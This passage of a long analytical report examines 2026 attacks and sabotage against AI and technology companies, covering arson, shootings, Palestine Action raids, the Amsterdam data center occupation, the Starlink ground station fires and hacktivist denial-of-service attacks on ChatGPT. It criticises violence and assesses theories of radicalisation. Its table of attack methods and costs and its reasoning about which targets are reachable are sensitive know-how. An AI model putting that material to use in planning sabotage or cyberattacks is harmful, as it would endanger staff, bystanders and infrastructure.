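It is also undecided whether the attack legally counts as terrorism. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat it as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the aim was to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted the promise without the condition, so many readers will have thought prosecutors had already decided.

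Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two other people over a shot allegedly fired toward the same property. The police suspected them of negligently discharging a gun, an offense that doesn't require intent to hit anyone. Counting the incident as an anti-AI attack would be a mistake unless evidence of such a motive appears.

### From a grievance to a target

Almost none of the millions of people who dislike data centers or fear AI become violent. Abrams and others draw on a framework by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a Canadian scholar of political violence. It is the most developed attempt so far to explain how AI might lead a few people to violence.

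Veilleux-Lepage begins by sorting the harms that people suffer from AI, or believe they suffer, into three domains. The first is the economic order. AI may take people's jobs and concentrate wealth in a few companies, while towns near data centers face higher electricity prices and strained water supplies. The second is state and institutional power, where people see governments failing to control AI or using it for surveillance and war. The third is the social and personal fabric, which covers loneliness, the loss of identity that can follow when a machine takes over someone's skilled work, and direct injuries, such as a suicide that a family blames on a chatbot.

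He turns next to the accountability gap, where an AI system contributes to a harm and no identifiable person seems to have decided it. Suppose a woman loses her disability benefit because a program scored her claim as doubtful. The official who signed the letter didn't choose the score, the engineers who wrote the scoring rule had never heard of her, and the agency's managers only bought the product, so they can all truthfully say that they didn't decide to take away her benefit.

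Veilleux-Lepage then cites research on political violence finding that people are more likely to act on their discontent when they have a particular person to blame. If they can't find the person who caused a harm, he argues, they tend to blame whoever is visible. The target might be a famous chief executive, a researcher with a public profile, a councilor who spoke up for a data center, or a building.

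Finally, courts, regulators, unions and welfare systems take years to adapt to a new technology, and AI is spreading much faster than that. People harmed by AI may conclude that complaining, voting and suing are useless. Most of them will give up or carry on campaigning. Veilleux-Lepage claims that violence will come from the few who do neither.

#### Lubrano's three grievances

Part of this analysis builds on *Stop the Machines*, Mauro Lubrano's book about anti-technology extremism since the Luddites, the English textile workers who began smashing machinery in 1811. Lubrano also divides grievances into three kinds, but he bases the division on what people think technology is doing to them.

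| Lubrano's grievance | What people believe technology is doing | Closest match in Veilleux-Lepage |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Taking jobs, exploiting workers, widening inequality | Economic order |
| Ontological | Draining life of meaning and weakening human identity and free choice | Social and personal fabric |
| Existential | Threatening humanity, nature or civilization | State and institutional power |

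In the last row, Veilleux-Lepage puts fear of extinction under institutional power because a person who resorts to violence over it must also believe that governments are too slow or too close to the industry to prevent the disaster. He also notes that this grievance differs from the others because the harm hasn't happened yet.

The two scholars disagree more about who is likely to act. Lubrano studied movements, in particular insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Veilleux-Lepage expects many attackers to come from outside any movement, which would make them hard to spot. The Counter Extremism Project says many counterterrorism systems look for known organizations, money trails or a clear ideology, and a resident furious about a planning decision may have none of these.

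#### How well does the theory hold up?

Veilleux-Lepage presents his framework as a theory, built from historical comparisons and a few early cases. He hasn't tested it against representative data and doesn't claim to predict whether or when attacks will happen. His examples come mostly from North America and Western Europe.

One objection to Veilleux-Lepage's theory is that the grievances he describes are far more common than violence. An NBC poll in March 2026 found that among Americans aged 18 to 34, unfavorable views of AI outnumbered favorable ones by 44 percentage points. If 50 million Americans held at least one of the grievances on his list, two attackers would amount to one in 25 million. Veilleux-Lepage answers that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and that other processes, such as radicalization in small groups, determine which few people act.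 That answer is reasonable, but a condition that tens of millions of people meet can't help a security team work out whom to worry about.

It is also unclear how well the accountability gap fits the April cases. Gibson had publicly backed a particular project, and a named commission had approved it at an open meeting, so the decision-makers were easy to identify. The gap may play a small part in explaining why Gibson was targeted rather than the commissioners who voted, since he was the best-known supporter. In the San Francisco case, the feared harm was in the future, and Altman runs one of the companies building advanced AI. Both men seem more likely to have been targeted for decisions they had openly made or defended than as stand-ins for someone who couldn't be found.

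Veilleux-Lepage recommends closing the gap by making identifiable people responsible for what AI systems do. But he also holds that a named target makes violence more likely, so publishing the name of a responsible manager could in principle make things worse by giving the woman someone to be angry at. The recommendation makes sense only if the name comes with something useful to her, such as an appeal that can restore her benefit.

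### Workers and researchers on the inside

Veilleux-Lepage treats insiders separately because they are already past the fences and guards. He describes two kinds, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other.

One possible attacker is the aggrieved worker, who has lost a job or pay to automation or feels that their skill is no longer worth anything. Workplace arson and sabotage have a long history, so such an attacker is plausible. The closest recent example is a fire in April 2026 at a huge warehouse in Ontario, California, which caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that a worker set it and filmed himself complaining about his wages. The case shows how much damage one angry employee could do, but he never mentioned AI, and the fire is evidence about low pay at least as much as about technology.

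The other is the disillusioned researcher, who comes to believe that they have helped build something catastrophic and that nobody in charge will stop it. When Veilleux-Lepage wrote, there was no documented case of an AI researcher committing or planning violence for this reason. Several senior people had resigned from leading AI companies over safety concerns and spoken publicly.

Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, the best-known American leakers of government secrets, released documents instead of destroying things when they lost faith in their institutions. Veilleux-Lepage thinks an AI researcher who loses faith in their lab might choose differently, because leaking only helps if the public has time to react. Someone who believes that disaster is close and irreversible may see no point in informing people and may try to disrupt the work directly.

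That argument is coherent, but no evidence supports it yet. It also overlooks some options. A researcher who thinks time is short can still go to a regulator, a journalist or a court, or persuade colleagues to leave, all of which would probably slow a company down more than a single act of sabotage. A company that took the argument too literally might start monitoring its most worried safety researchers. It would then lose the people most likely to warn it about a real problem and give the rest good reason to think internal channels were closed.

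### Earlier attacks on scientists and executives

People have attacked scientists and business leaders over technology before. The most famous attacker is Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, whose 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23 over 17 years. His targets included computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives, whom he attacked as representatives of an industrial system he thought was destroying human freedom. From 2011 a Mexican group, Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje, targeted nanotechnology and computer science researchers and claimed responsibility for a killing. In 2012 two Italian anarchists shot the head of a nuclear engineering company in the legs.

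These were individuals or tiny groups. The animal-rights campaigns against laboratories from the 1980s to the 2000s are a more worrying precedent because they were part of a much larger, mostly lawful movement. Small extremist factions moved from damaging property to sending letter bombs and intimidating researchers and their families. They argued that laws protecting a terrible harm had no moral force, so anyone who could stop the harm was entitled to. The intimidation drove some researchers out of the field, which was part of what the extremists wanted.

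The movement against nuclear power and weapons is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that fear of a global disaster leads naturally to attacks on people. Its members also feared a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, had supporters with scientific training, and faced governments that often ignored them. Yet the movement stayed mostly peaceful for decades, apart from some damage to property.

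There were exceptions. Some in the anti-nuclear movement turned to sabotage after police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100 others at a 1977 protest against a French reactor at Creys-Malville. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared anti-nuclear movements and found that governments that talked to their opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation. The Luddites may be a similar case, since violence over machinery seems to have faded once regulation and welfare arrived, though historians dispute this.

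Closed political channels can't fully explain the violence, however. Kaczynski lived in a democracy and could have published, campaigned or run for office. A lone attacker's choice presumably depends on whether he believes peaceful methods are hopeless, and he may believe this even when they are working quite well. Lists of precedents are also biased, because people who study political violence collect the causes that led to it. Many other technologies must have frightened people without leading to any attacks.

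The fatal shooting of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024 had nothing to do with technology, but it may have changed how some people regard violence against executives. Luigi Mangione is accused of the killing, and a judge has postponed his federal trial to January 2027 (Deese, 2026, *Luigi Mangione federal trial pushed back to January 2027*). In an Emerson College poll taken about a week after the killing, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 considered it completely or somewhat acceptable. Approving of violence in a poll is very different from committing it. Still, the man accused of setting the warehouse fire allegedly compared his act to the Thompson killing and said that many people would understand. If he did, public approval of one attack may have encouraged another in a different industry.

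### Is there a new wave of terrorism?

The most careful assessment to date is *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study examines the record of anti-AI violence in the United States and compares it with how earlier terrorist causes began. Exame describes the findings in detail.

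CSIS defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. It counts two such attacks, the shooting at Gibson's home and the firebombing of Altman's, neither of which killed anyone. CSIS found no link between the attackers, no organization directing them, and no sign that independent attackers were influencing one another. It concludes that AI could become a motive for terrorism in the United States but that these cases don't amount to a wave.

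Even the count of two confirmed anti-AI terrorist attacks could fall to one or zero, because the definition requires an intention to kill. In the first case, nobody knows who the shooter was, so CSIS infers the intention from the 13 bullets fired through the front door of an occupied house, which is reasonable but not proof. In the second case, the defense denies any such intention, and a court could agree.

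The definition also excludes many less serious acts. By early September 2026, people had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's license-plate cameras, which use AI. The Soufan Center (2026) describes "coning", in which activists stop driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Both are hostile acts against AI products, but neither involves trying to kill anyone, so counting them with the April attacks as evidence of rising anti-AI terrorism would conflate very different things.

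Abrams is more alarmed than CSIS. In June 2026 she wrote that anti-technology violence was accelerating and that AI was producing a distinct extremist worldview. Besides the April attacks, she cites an alleged plot to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones. The plot's connection to AI is weak. According to a court document, one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group whose many complaints included data centers' water use. The CSIS study, published four months later, still listed only the two April attacks. This doesn't look like acceleration, although half a year is a short time to judge by.

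CSIS would revise its view if attackers began to coordinate or copy each other's methods and targets, if extremist communities or organized violent groups openly endorsed attacks on AI, or if the belief spread that protests and elections cannot stop the technology. CSIS cites the African National Congress in South Africa as an example of the effect such a belief can have. After police shot protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the organization, some of its members decided that peaceful politics had become impossible, and an armed wing began a sabotage campaign in 1961.

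Some extremists are already trying to use opposition to AI for their own ends. CSIS found white supremacists in Michigan and Texas attaching antisemitic messages to opposition to data centers, but didn't find them organizing attacks. Meanwhile, political parties and civic groups have taken up AI in ordinary arguments about jobs, privacy and corporate power, which gives angry people an alternative to violence. Veilleux-Lepage, Abrams and CSIS all warn the authorities against treating peaceful opponents as suspects. Abrams says some law enforcement agencies have begun monitoring local opposition to data centers as a possible security threat.

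### Do warnings of extinction feed violence?

After Moreno-Gama's arrest, some people blamed those who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. The headline of Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer", a nickname for people who think this is likely. Altman wrote that everyone should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him that week may have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). The FBI's affidavit doesn't mention the profile.

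A connection between fear of extinction and violence is plausible. Someone who sincerely believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone, including his own family, has a much stronger apparent reason for violence than someone worried about his electricity bill. Veilleux-Lepage points out that such a person wouldn't need to distort what he had read. Respectable people do say that AI may cause extinction, that particular companies are racing to build it, and that governments are failing to respond. He would only have to add that lawful methods can't work in time and that it falls to him to act.

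But groups that campaign for a pause in AI development reject that addition. Their strategy assumes that voters and governments can still be persuaded. PauseAI, one such group, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another organization that warns about advanced AI, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. Ward said that her client had been publicly advocating peaceful measures.

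Like the campaigners, heads of AI companies have given these warnings, and Altman wrote in the same post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". If talk of extinction is to blame for the violence, the industry shares that blame.

On the available evidence, warnings of extinction do not explain the attack on Gibson either. The note on his doorstep was about data centers, and the dispute in his district concerned land, pollution and power. The warnings are relevant at most to the other case, in which the defense says the accused was psychotic. People in psychosis often build their fears out of whatever they have been reading, so the warnings could have shaped the accused's choice of target without being the reason he became dangerous.

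If the warnings are correct and AI might kill everyone, people need to hear about it, and the possibility that one listener in many millions will react violently is a poor reason for silence. Climate scientists and opponents of nuclear weapons have faced the same problem. Speakers can, however, control how they talk about individuals. Saying that a company's work is dangerous and should be illegal gives listeners something lawful to demand, whereas calling a named executive a mass murderer whom no law will ever stop gives them much less. Campaigners could stop talking about executives this way without softening their view of the risk.

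The case of one accused man isn't enough to show how much any of these factors matters. If it goes to trial, evidence about what he read, when he became ill and when he began planning could at least show whether the illness or the belief came first.

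## Why does supplying a state at war make a technology company a target?

The April 2026 attacks seem to have been about what technology companies were building. A company can also attract hostility because of who its customers are. When an army uses a company's software in a bombing campaign, some people blame the company as well, even if its staff chose no targets. Complicity-based targeting means attacking a company because the attacker believes its products enable harm that someone else commits.

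Suppose a man in Leeds believes that a foreign army is killing civilians. He can't reach the generals and ministers who give the orders, because they live 2,000 miles away behind armed guards, and he no longer expects his own government to restrain them. But a company that sells parts to the army has a factory 20 minutes from his house. He decides that since he can stop the parts, he has a duty to. Many people who also want to act against the supplier do so lawfully, by picketing the factory, boycotting the company or writing to their member of parliament, but he decides to break in.

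### Does the reasoning hold?

The harm abroad may be real and well documented, and if so, a public relations campaign will not end people's anger. There is usually much less evidence of the product's role in that harm. An army that buys cloud storage might use it for payroll or for recordings of intercepted phone calls, and outsiders often can't tell which.

Campaigners can sometimes influence government decision-makers, though this is harder than raiding a factory. In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 licenses for arms exports to Israel, after a legal review and months of campaigning and litigation. Campaigners thought this was far too little, but ministers can restrict dozens of suppliers with one decision, while a raid stops one factory for a while.

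Attackers choose from the companies they can find and reach, so they are more likely to target a well-known brand or a nearby building with weak fences than an obscure firm that makes an essential part. The company they attack may therefore not be the supplier that matters most to the army.

The weakest step is usually the assumption that interrupting the supply reduces the harm. Take Calder Fen Cloud, the invented compute provider with a tenant that has signed a contract with a defense ministry. Suppose the ministry gets 5% of its computing through Calder Fen, sabotage stops the site for ten days, and the ministry moves 90% of the lost work elsewhere. It loses

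5% × (10 ÷ 365) × 10% ≈ 0.014%

of a year's computing. Calder Fen's two other tenants, which have nothing to do with the war, may lose the full ten days, and so may their customers.

A saboteur could object that this calculation misses the purpose of the attack, which is to make war contracts so expensive, through repairs, guards and insurance, that suppliers stop bidding for them. The theory is coherent, and two long campaigns offer some evidence on it.

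### From Litton to Elbit

On October 14, 1982, a small Canadian group called Direct Action bombed a Litton Industries factory in Toronto that made guidance systems for American cruise missiles. The group feared nuclear war, though the people who could start one were in Washington and Moscow. It phoned in a warning, but the bomb went off early, before everyone had left, and injured about ten people. Direct Action apologized for the injuries and partly blamed the police and the factory's guards. Police arrested the group's five members three months later.

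The bombing did not stop the missiles, which the United States began testing over Canada in 1984. Peaceful campaigners, who had been leafleting and picketing the same factory since before the attack, then had to explain to the public that they had no part in the bombing.

Palestine Action, founded in Britain in 2020, followed the same reasoning but used different methods and acted on a much larger scale. Its main target was the British business of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer. Most of its several hundred actions involved blocking or occupying buildings, spraying graffiti and breaking windows, according to The Straits Times' *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (2026). Some were far more serious, including an August 2024 raid on an Elbit site near Bristol. Activists caused more than £1 million in damage there, and one of them fractured a police officer's spine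 with a sledgehammer. A judge jailed four of the raiders in June 2026.

On December 3, 2026, a London jury convicted eight more activists of criminal damage and burglary for a June 2024 raid on Instro Precision, an Elbit subsidiary that makes optical equipment for military surveillance and targeting. The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026) reports that six of them were also convicted of violent disorder. Prosecutors said the group overwhelmed one guard with fireworks and smoke bombs.

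The targets also spread beyond the supplier itself. Jewish News' *JLC and CST permitted to intervene in Palestine Action Supreme Court appeal* quotes a court submission by two Jewish organizations, which says Palestine Action moved from Elbit to its landlords, insurers and bankers, and then to targets chosen for "propaganda value", including Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses. The two organizations want the court to keep the ban on the group, so they have an interest in this account. But the pattern is plausible, because it's unclear where complicity ends, and almost every large company is within a few contracts of some army. Calder Fen, which only rents chips to a developer that sells to a ministry, is in much the same position as Elbit's landlords.

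The campaign against Elbit may have changed where the company works in Britain, but any effect on how much it sells was too small to show against the demand that wars create. In 2022 Elbit sold a business in Oldham whose factory activists had attacked repeatedly, and Palestine Action claimed credit for the sale. Elbit's worldwide revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in 2020 to about $6.8 billion in 2024.

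#### The ban

The British government banned Palestine Action as a terrorist organization in July 2025, after activists broke into a Royal Air Force base and damaged two planes. Estimates of the damage range from £1.7 million to £15 million. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it now carries up to 14 years in prison.

The High Court ruled the UK's ban on Palestine Action unlawful in February 2026. Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in June. The Court of Appeal described the group as a covert organization that uses secret cells. The Supreme Court heard a further appeal by a co-founder, Huda Ammori, in November and put off its decision, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). It had not ruled by December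 3, so the ban remains in force.

Ammori's lawyers say that officials judged only three of the group's 385 actions to be terrorism. The government points to how serious the worst ones were and says the group was escalating. The judges have to decide how much weight to give a few grave attacks against hundreds of lesser ones.

Most of the people arrested under the ban on Palestine Action had damaged no property. Police have made more than 4,000 arrests over support for the group, many of people holding signs. The arrests up to June made up over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 2001. Nation.Cymru's *Palestine Action terror ban was lawful, Court of Appeal rules* quotes the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, as saying that protest in support of the Palestinian cause remains a fundamental right. The appeal judges accepted that the ban could still frighten people out of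 lawful protest.

The UK's ban on Palestine Action hasn't ended raids on alleged military suppliers. According to UA.News' *Palestine Action challenges ban in UK Supreme Court*, a new group called People Against Genocide says it entered a communications company in Hertfordshire and smashed satellite dishes. The group alleges that the company supplies Elbit and the Israeli military.

### The occupation in Amsterdam

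On November 6, 2026, activists climbed and cut through the fence of a building site in Amsterdam's Sloterdijk district, where Pure Data Centres is developing three towers for Microsoft. The Dutch activist collective Geef Tegengas (roughly "push back") organized the action, and some of its members climbed a crane and hung a banner against data centers and AI. Activists had occupied the same site in June.

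The group wants the project stopped altogether. In its statement in Blik op Nieuws' *Honderden activisten bezetten bouwplaats datacenter Amsterdam*, it accuses Microsoft of hosting data for the Israeli military and for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It also complains about housing, drinking water, the electricity grid and the power of big technology companies. Alleged complicity in a war was therefore one motive among several. That accusation also doesn't fit the site well, because the building was unfinished and can't have stored any military data.

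Fossielvrij NL, a climate group that opposes data centers over their energy use, held a separate gathering nearby. Metro's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026) describes about a hundred people standing outside the site and listening to speeches. A company's security team should not treat them as the same kind of threat as the people on the crane.

Accounts differ on the number of occupiers. Metro's reporter saw dozens, Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026) reported around 100, and the organizers claimed hundreds. Police first estimated 150 to 200 arrests and later reported 218, according to Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). If most of those arrested were inside the fence, the organizers' count was more accurate than the early press reports.

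Geef Tegengas also said it had stopped construction. Metro reported only that nobody was working there that Friday, so the occupation may not have stopped any work. No independent source has confirmed the organizers' claim that the towers will use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households.

Police said the activists forced their way in, damaged several things and were carrying items that probably came from the site. Public accounts give no figure for the damage. ABC Color's *La policía desaloja una protesta contra un centro de datos de Microsoft* (2026) reports that riot officers used batons and pepper spray after the mayor, Femke Halsema, banned the demonstration around midday. By the next afternoon police had released everyone they had arrested. The data center company was filing a complaint for trespass, vandalism and burglary.

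Police mostly described trespass and property damage at the Microsoft data center protest, although there were also clashes with officers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* is more alarming than the record supports. Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not accept illegal or dangerous actions, according to Fakti.bg's *Around 200 people detained during protest against Microsoft center in Amsterdam*.

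### Who set fire to the Starlink station?

Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Around September 23, 2026, someone set fire to a Starlink ground station at Wola Krobowska, near Warsaw. Arrests in the case suggest that the culprit was not an activist who objected to Starlink's role in the war.

German police detained two Turkish citizens on October 12. A Stuttgart court later approved their extradition, describing them as suspected of setting the fire for Russian intelligence, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Mają należeć do gangu Daltonów* (2026). Germany then handed them over to Poland, Super Express' *Mieli działać na zlecenie rosyjskich służb. Niemcy wydali Polsce podejrzanych* (2026) reported on December 3. UA.News' *Niemcy przekazały Polsce dwóch podejrzanych o podpalenie stacji Starlink* describes the pair as German citizens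 of Turkish background and says prosecutors would probably charge them with sabotage within days.

Investigators believe others were involved. The Insider's *German police arrest Turkish man suspected of organizing arson attack* reports that Germany is holding a third man, who allegedly gave the two their instructions from German territory. Polish security officers detained another person who allegedly studied the station's security and sent pictures to a handler. Der Spiegel, a German magazine, reports that the suspects may belong to a Turkish gang called the Daltons, or that people close to the gang may have hired them. No court has tested these claims, and an extradition ruling does not decide guilt.

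Similar fires followed in Bulgaria and Lithuania within four weeks. The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries* (2026) reports that Lithuanian police attribute both to the same two men and think the suspects in Poland were connected to them. In Lithuania, security services had warned the company beforehand, and extra guarding helped prevent serious damage, according to The Insider's *Lithuania reports attempted arson attack on Starlink equipment*.

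The people involved may have had different motives. The men who allegedly lit the fire may have wanted only to be paid. Whoever commissioned it may have wanted to cut off Ukraine's army, though the station kept working. Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany detains two Turkish citizens over Polish Starlink blaze* (2026) reports that Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, gave this as the motive the day after the attack. No one had been arrested yet, so he was presumably reasoning from what the station does. The later evidence about hired men and a handler makes his view more likely but doesn't prove it. Lithuanian police were still investigating possible links to Russia at the end of October. Russia dismisses such accusations as "anti-Russian hysteria", according to Newsbeast's *Δύο Τούρκοι συνελήφθησαν στη Γερμανία για τη φωτιά σε σταθμό Starlink* (2026).

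For now, the most likely explanation is that somebody ordered the arson, with Russian intelligence the leading suspect. A security team that guessed the motive from Starlink's role in Ukraine might have monitored activists' posts and missed a hired crew with no public opinions.

The same caution applies to a fire in March 2026 at LPP Holding, a Czech arms company. *Zatrzymanie obywateli RP w związku z podpaleniem na terytorium Republiki Czeskiej* (2026), an announcement by Poland's internal security agency (ABW), says that the company works with Elbit on drones and that officers detained two Poles accused of helping the arsonists. The link to Elbit isn't evidence of a pro-Palestinian motive, though it makes one easy to imagine.

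### How a supplier becomes visible

To target a company for complicity in a war, an attacker must first know that it supplies a military fighting that war. Companies often announce this themselves. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the news spread worldwide within hours. A contract shows that a company sells to the military, but rarely shows how the military uses the product.

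Reports that an army used a product to choose targets are much more damaging. The best-known case is Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by using software to analyze drone video and now runs on a system from the American company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

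The system reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had published no findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

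That answer may well be accurate, since a company whose model runs inside another company's product on a classified network can't see much. But it leaves an accountability gap. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, some of the anger will be directed at Amodei and Palantir's executives, who are much more visible than the officer who approved the strike.

#### Iran's lists

A government at war can also publicly name the companies it considers enemies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards issued one list of technology companies early in March 2026 and another at the end of the month. The second list called the companies "legitimate targets" and warned their employees to get at least a kilometer away from their offices. Security Boulevard's *Iran Calls U.S. Tech Companies ‘Legitimate Targets,’ Threatens to Attack* names 18 organizations on the second list, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, Palantir,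 the bank JPMorgan and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The Guards said they were threatening the companies because American technology and AI companies were the main element in designing and tracking targets for assassination.

The Guards' list of 18 companies is a poor guide to which companies supplied the war. Anthropic, whose model reportedly ran inside Maven, isn't on it, while Apple and HP are. The Guards seem to have chosen famous American companies, many with offices in the Gulf. Retaliation was probably also a motive. *The Islamic Republic of Iran Attacks U.S. and Allied Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, says the Guards called for strikes on American and Israeli banks in mid-March, after a missile reportedly hit a digital security center that served one of Iran's largest banks. On April 3 the Guards threatened a data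 center that OpenAI was building in Abu Dhabi.

Under the laws of war, a building loses its protection only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, so publishing a company's name doesn't make the company a lawful target. A data center running targeting software might meet both conditions, but a sales office would not.

The threats were serious because Iranian drones had already hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Intel replied that it was taking steps to protect its workers and facilities in the region. It did not argue about its role in the war, and doing so probably wouldn't have got it off the list. Sympathizers and front groups elsewhere can also choose targets from such a list, and they may keep doing so after a ceasefire.

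### Do concessions reduce attacks?

A company under this kind of pressure can change what it sells. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of phone calls made by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's own review found evidence supporting parts of the story. In September the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but kept its other business with Israel's defense ministry.

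Google had made a similar decision in 2018, when it chose not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of its employees objected to the work.

| Company | What it did | What happened to the supply | What happened to the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litton, 1982 | Carried on making guidance systems | The missile program continued | Police arrested the bombers within months; peaceful protest went on |
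| Google, 2018 | Let its Maven contract end | Palantir and others took over the work | Staff protests over Maven died down; Iran named Google in 2026 |
| Elbit, from 2020 | Kept its British business, but sold one much-attacked site | Worldwide revenue grew | Raids became more destructive, and a new group has claimed one since the ban |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Cut off some services to one unit | The unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere | Activists occupied the Amsterdam site twice in 2026; Iran named Microsoft |

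Neither conceding to critics nor refusing clearly protected companies. Microsoft and Google made concessions and still ended up on Iran's list, while Elbit mostly refused and suffered years of raids. But four cases are too few to show whether concessions help. Nobody knows how many people would have occupied the Amsterdam site if Microsoft had kept serving Unit 8200, and both Microsoft and Google continued to sell to armed forces, so their critics still had reasons to object.

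The concessions seem to have worked best on people who had asked for the exact change the company made. Google's employees wanted the company out of Maven, and they had less to protest about once it left. Geef Tegengas wants to keep the Amsterdam towers from ever opening, and no change to a contract with Israel would satisfy it. The Revolutionary Guards made no demand that a company could have met during the war.

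Companies further down the supply chain can probably stop the attacks by giving in. A landlord that ends Elbit's lease loses a tenant but avoids repeated damage to its property. This puts other landlords at risk, because the activists have learned that landlords give way and can move on to the next one. Ransom payments similarly encourage attacks on other victims.

It matters whose actions a policy change rewards. Journalists, employees and Microsoft's own investigators brought about its decision, and it would be good if other companies learned from this that careful reporting can change a contract. Refusing a justified change because some violent people also want it would give those people a say over the company's policy. A company does better to act on its own evidence and publish its reasons, before a break-in if it can, because a change announced the week after one will look like a response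 to it, whatever reasons the company gives.

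## What have hacktivists and front groups done to technology suppliers during wars?

Hacktivists can join a war from another continent, at much less risk than the activists who had to raid Elbit's factories in person, many of whom ended up in court. Some groups that call themselves hacktivists are fronts for a government. In the Iran war of 2026, one such group erased tens of thousands of devices at an American company in about three hours. Dozens of other groups announced attacks almost every day, but most of these attacks did little harm.

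### What the methods cost

Wartime hacktivists and front groups rely mainly on denial-of-service attacks, leaks, doxxing and boasting. A few can also carry out wiper attacks, which are intrusions meant to destroy data or disable machines, with no offer to restore them.

| Method | Cost to the attacker | Harm to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service attack | As little as $150 a day to hire | Minutes or hours offline, rarely any lasting damage |
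| Leak | An intrusion, or nothing if the data is old | Exposes customers and staff, and helps later fraud |
| Doxxing | Some searching, or one stolen staff list | Fear and harassment, possibly violence |
| Wiper attack | Skilled work to gain powerful access | Weeks of shutdown, and permanent loss without good backups |
| Exaggerated claim | A few minutes | Alarm, wasted staff time, worried customers |

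A group called Anonymous Sudan charged as little as $150 a day for up to 100 attacks a day, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024). Such attacks can be hard to block. Fortune (2023) explains that the group sent requests resembling those of real users, each of which made the victim's servers do some work. A chatbot may be more exposed to these attacks than an ordinary website, because answering even a short question takes much more computing than sending a stored page.

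Leaks can take even less effort. In March 2026, a group called RuskiNet republished Israeli bank data that had already leaked in 2025, according to *Iran vs. Israel & US Cyber War 2026* (2026), a daily log of the war by the security company SOCRadar.

### Anonymous Sudan and ChatGPT

ChatGPT suffered repeated outages on November 8, 2023, a month into the war in Gaza. OpenAI blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" (a denial-of-service attack from many machines at once), according to Paganini's *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services* (2023). Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on the messaging app Telegram and cited OpenAI's ties with Israel as one reason. OpenAI didn't name an attacker, and Insurance Journal (2023) noted that Bloomberg could not verify the group's claim.

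In December 2023 Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for another outage, which lasted about 40 minutes. It promised to continue until OpenAI dismissed a senior employee, whom it accused of supporting genocide, and until ChatGPT stopped "having dehumanizing views of Palestinians", according to Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023). Neither demand concerned a military contract, so an AI developer can apparently become a wartime target because of what one employee posts or what its model writes.

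In October 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers, aged 22 and 27, with running Anonymous Sudan. The Record's *Sudanese brothers charged for ‘Anonymous Sudan’ attacks targeting critical infrastructure* reports that both face a charge of conspiracy to damage protected computers, and the younger faces three further counts of damaging them. Many security experts had believed that Russia was behind the group, but CrowdStrike, a security company, called the indictment strong evidence against the theory that it was a government front. The indictment contains only allegations, but if they are right, experts mistook two young men for a state, and the brothers interrupted one of the world's most popular AI services with software that they also rented out.

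### The coalition of 2026

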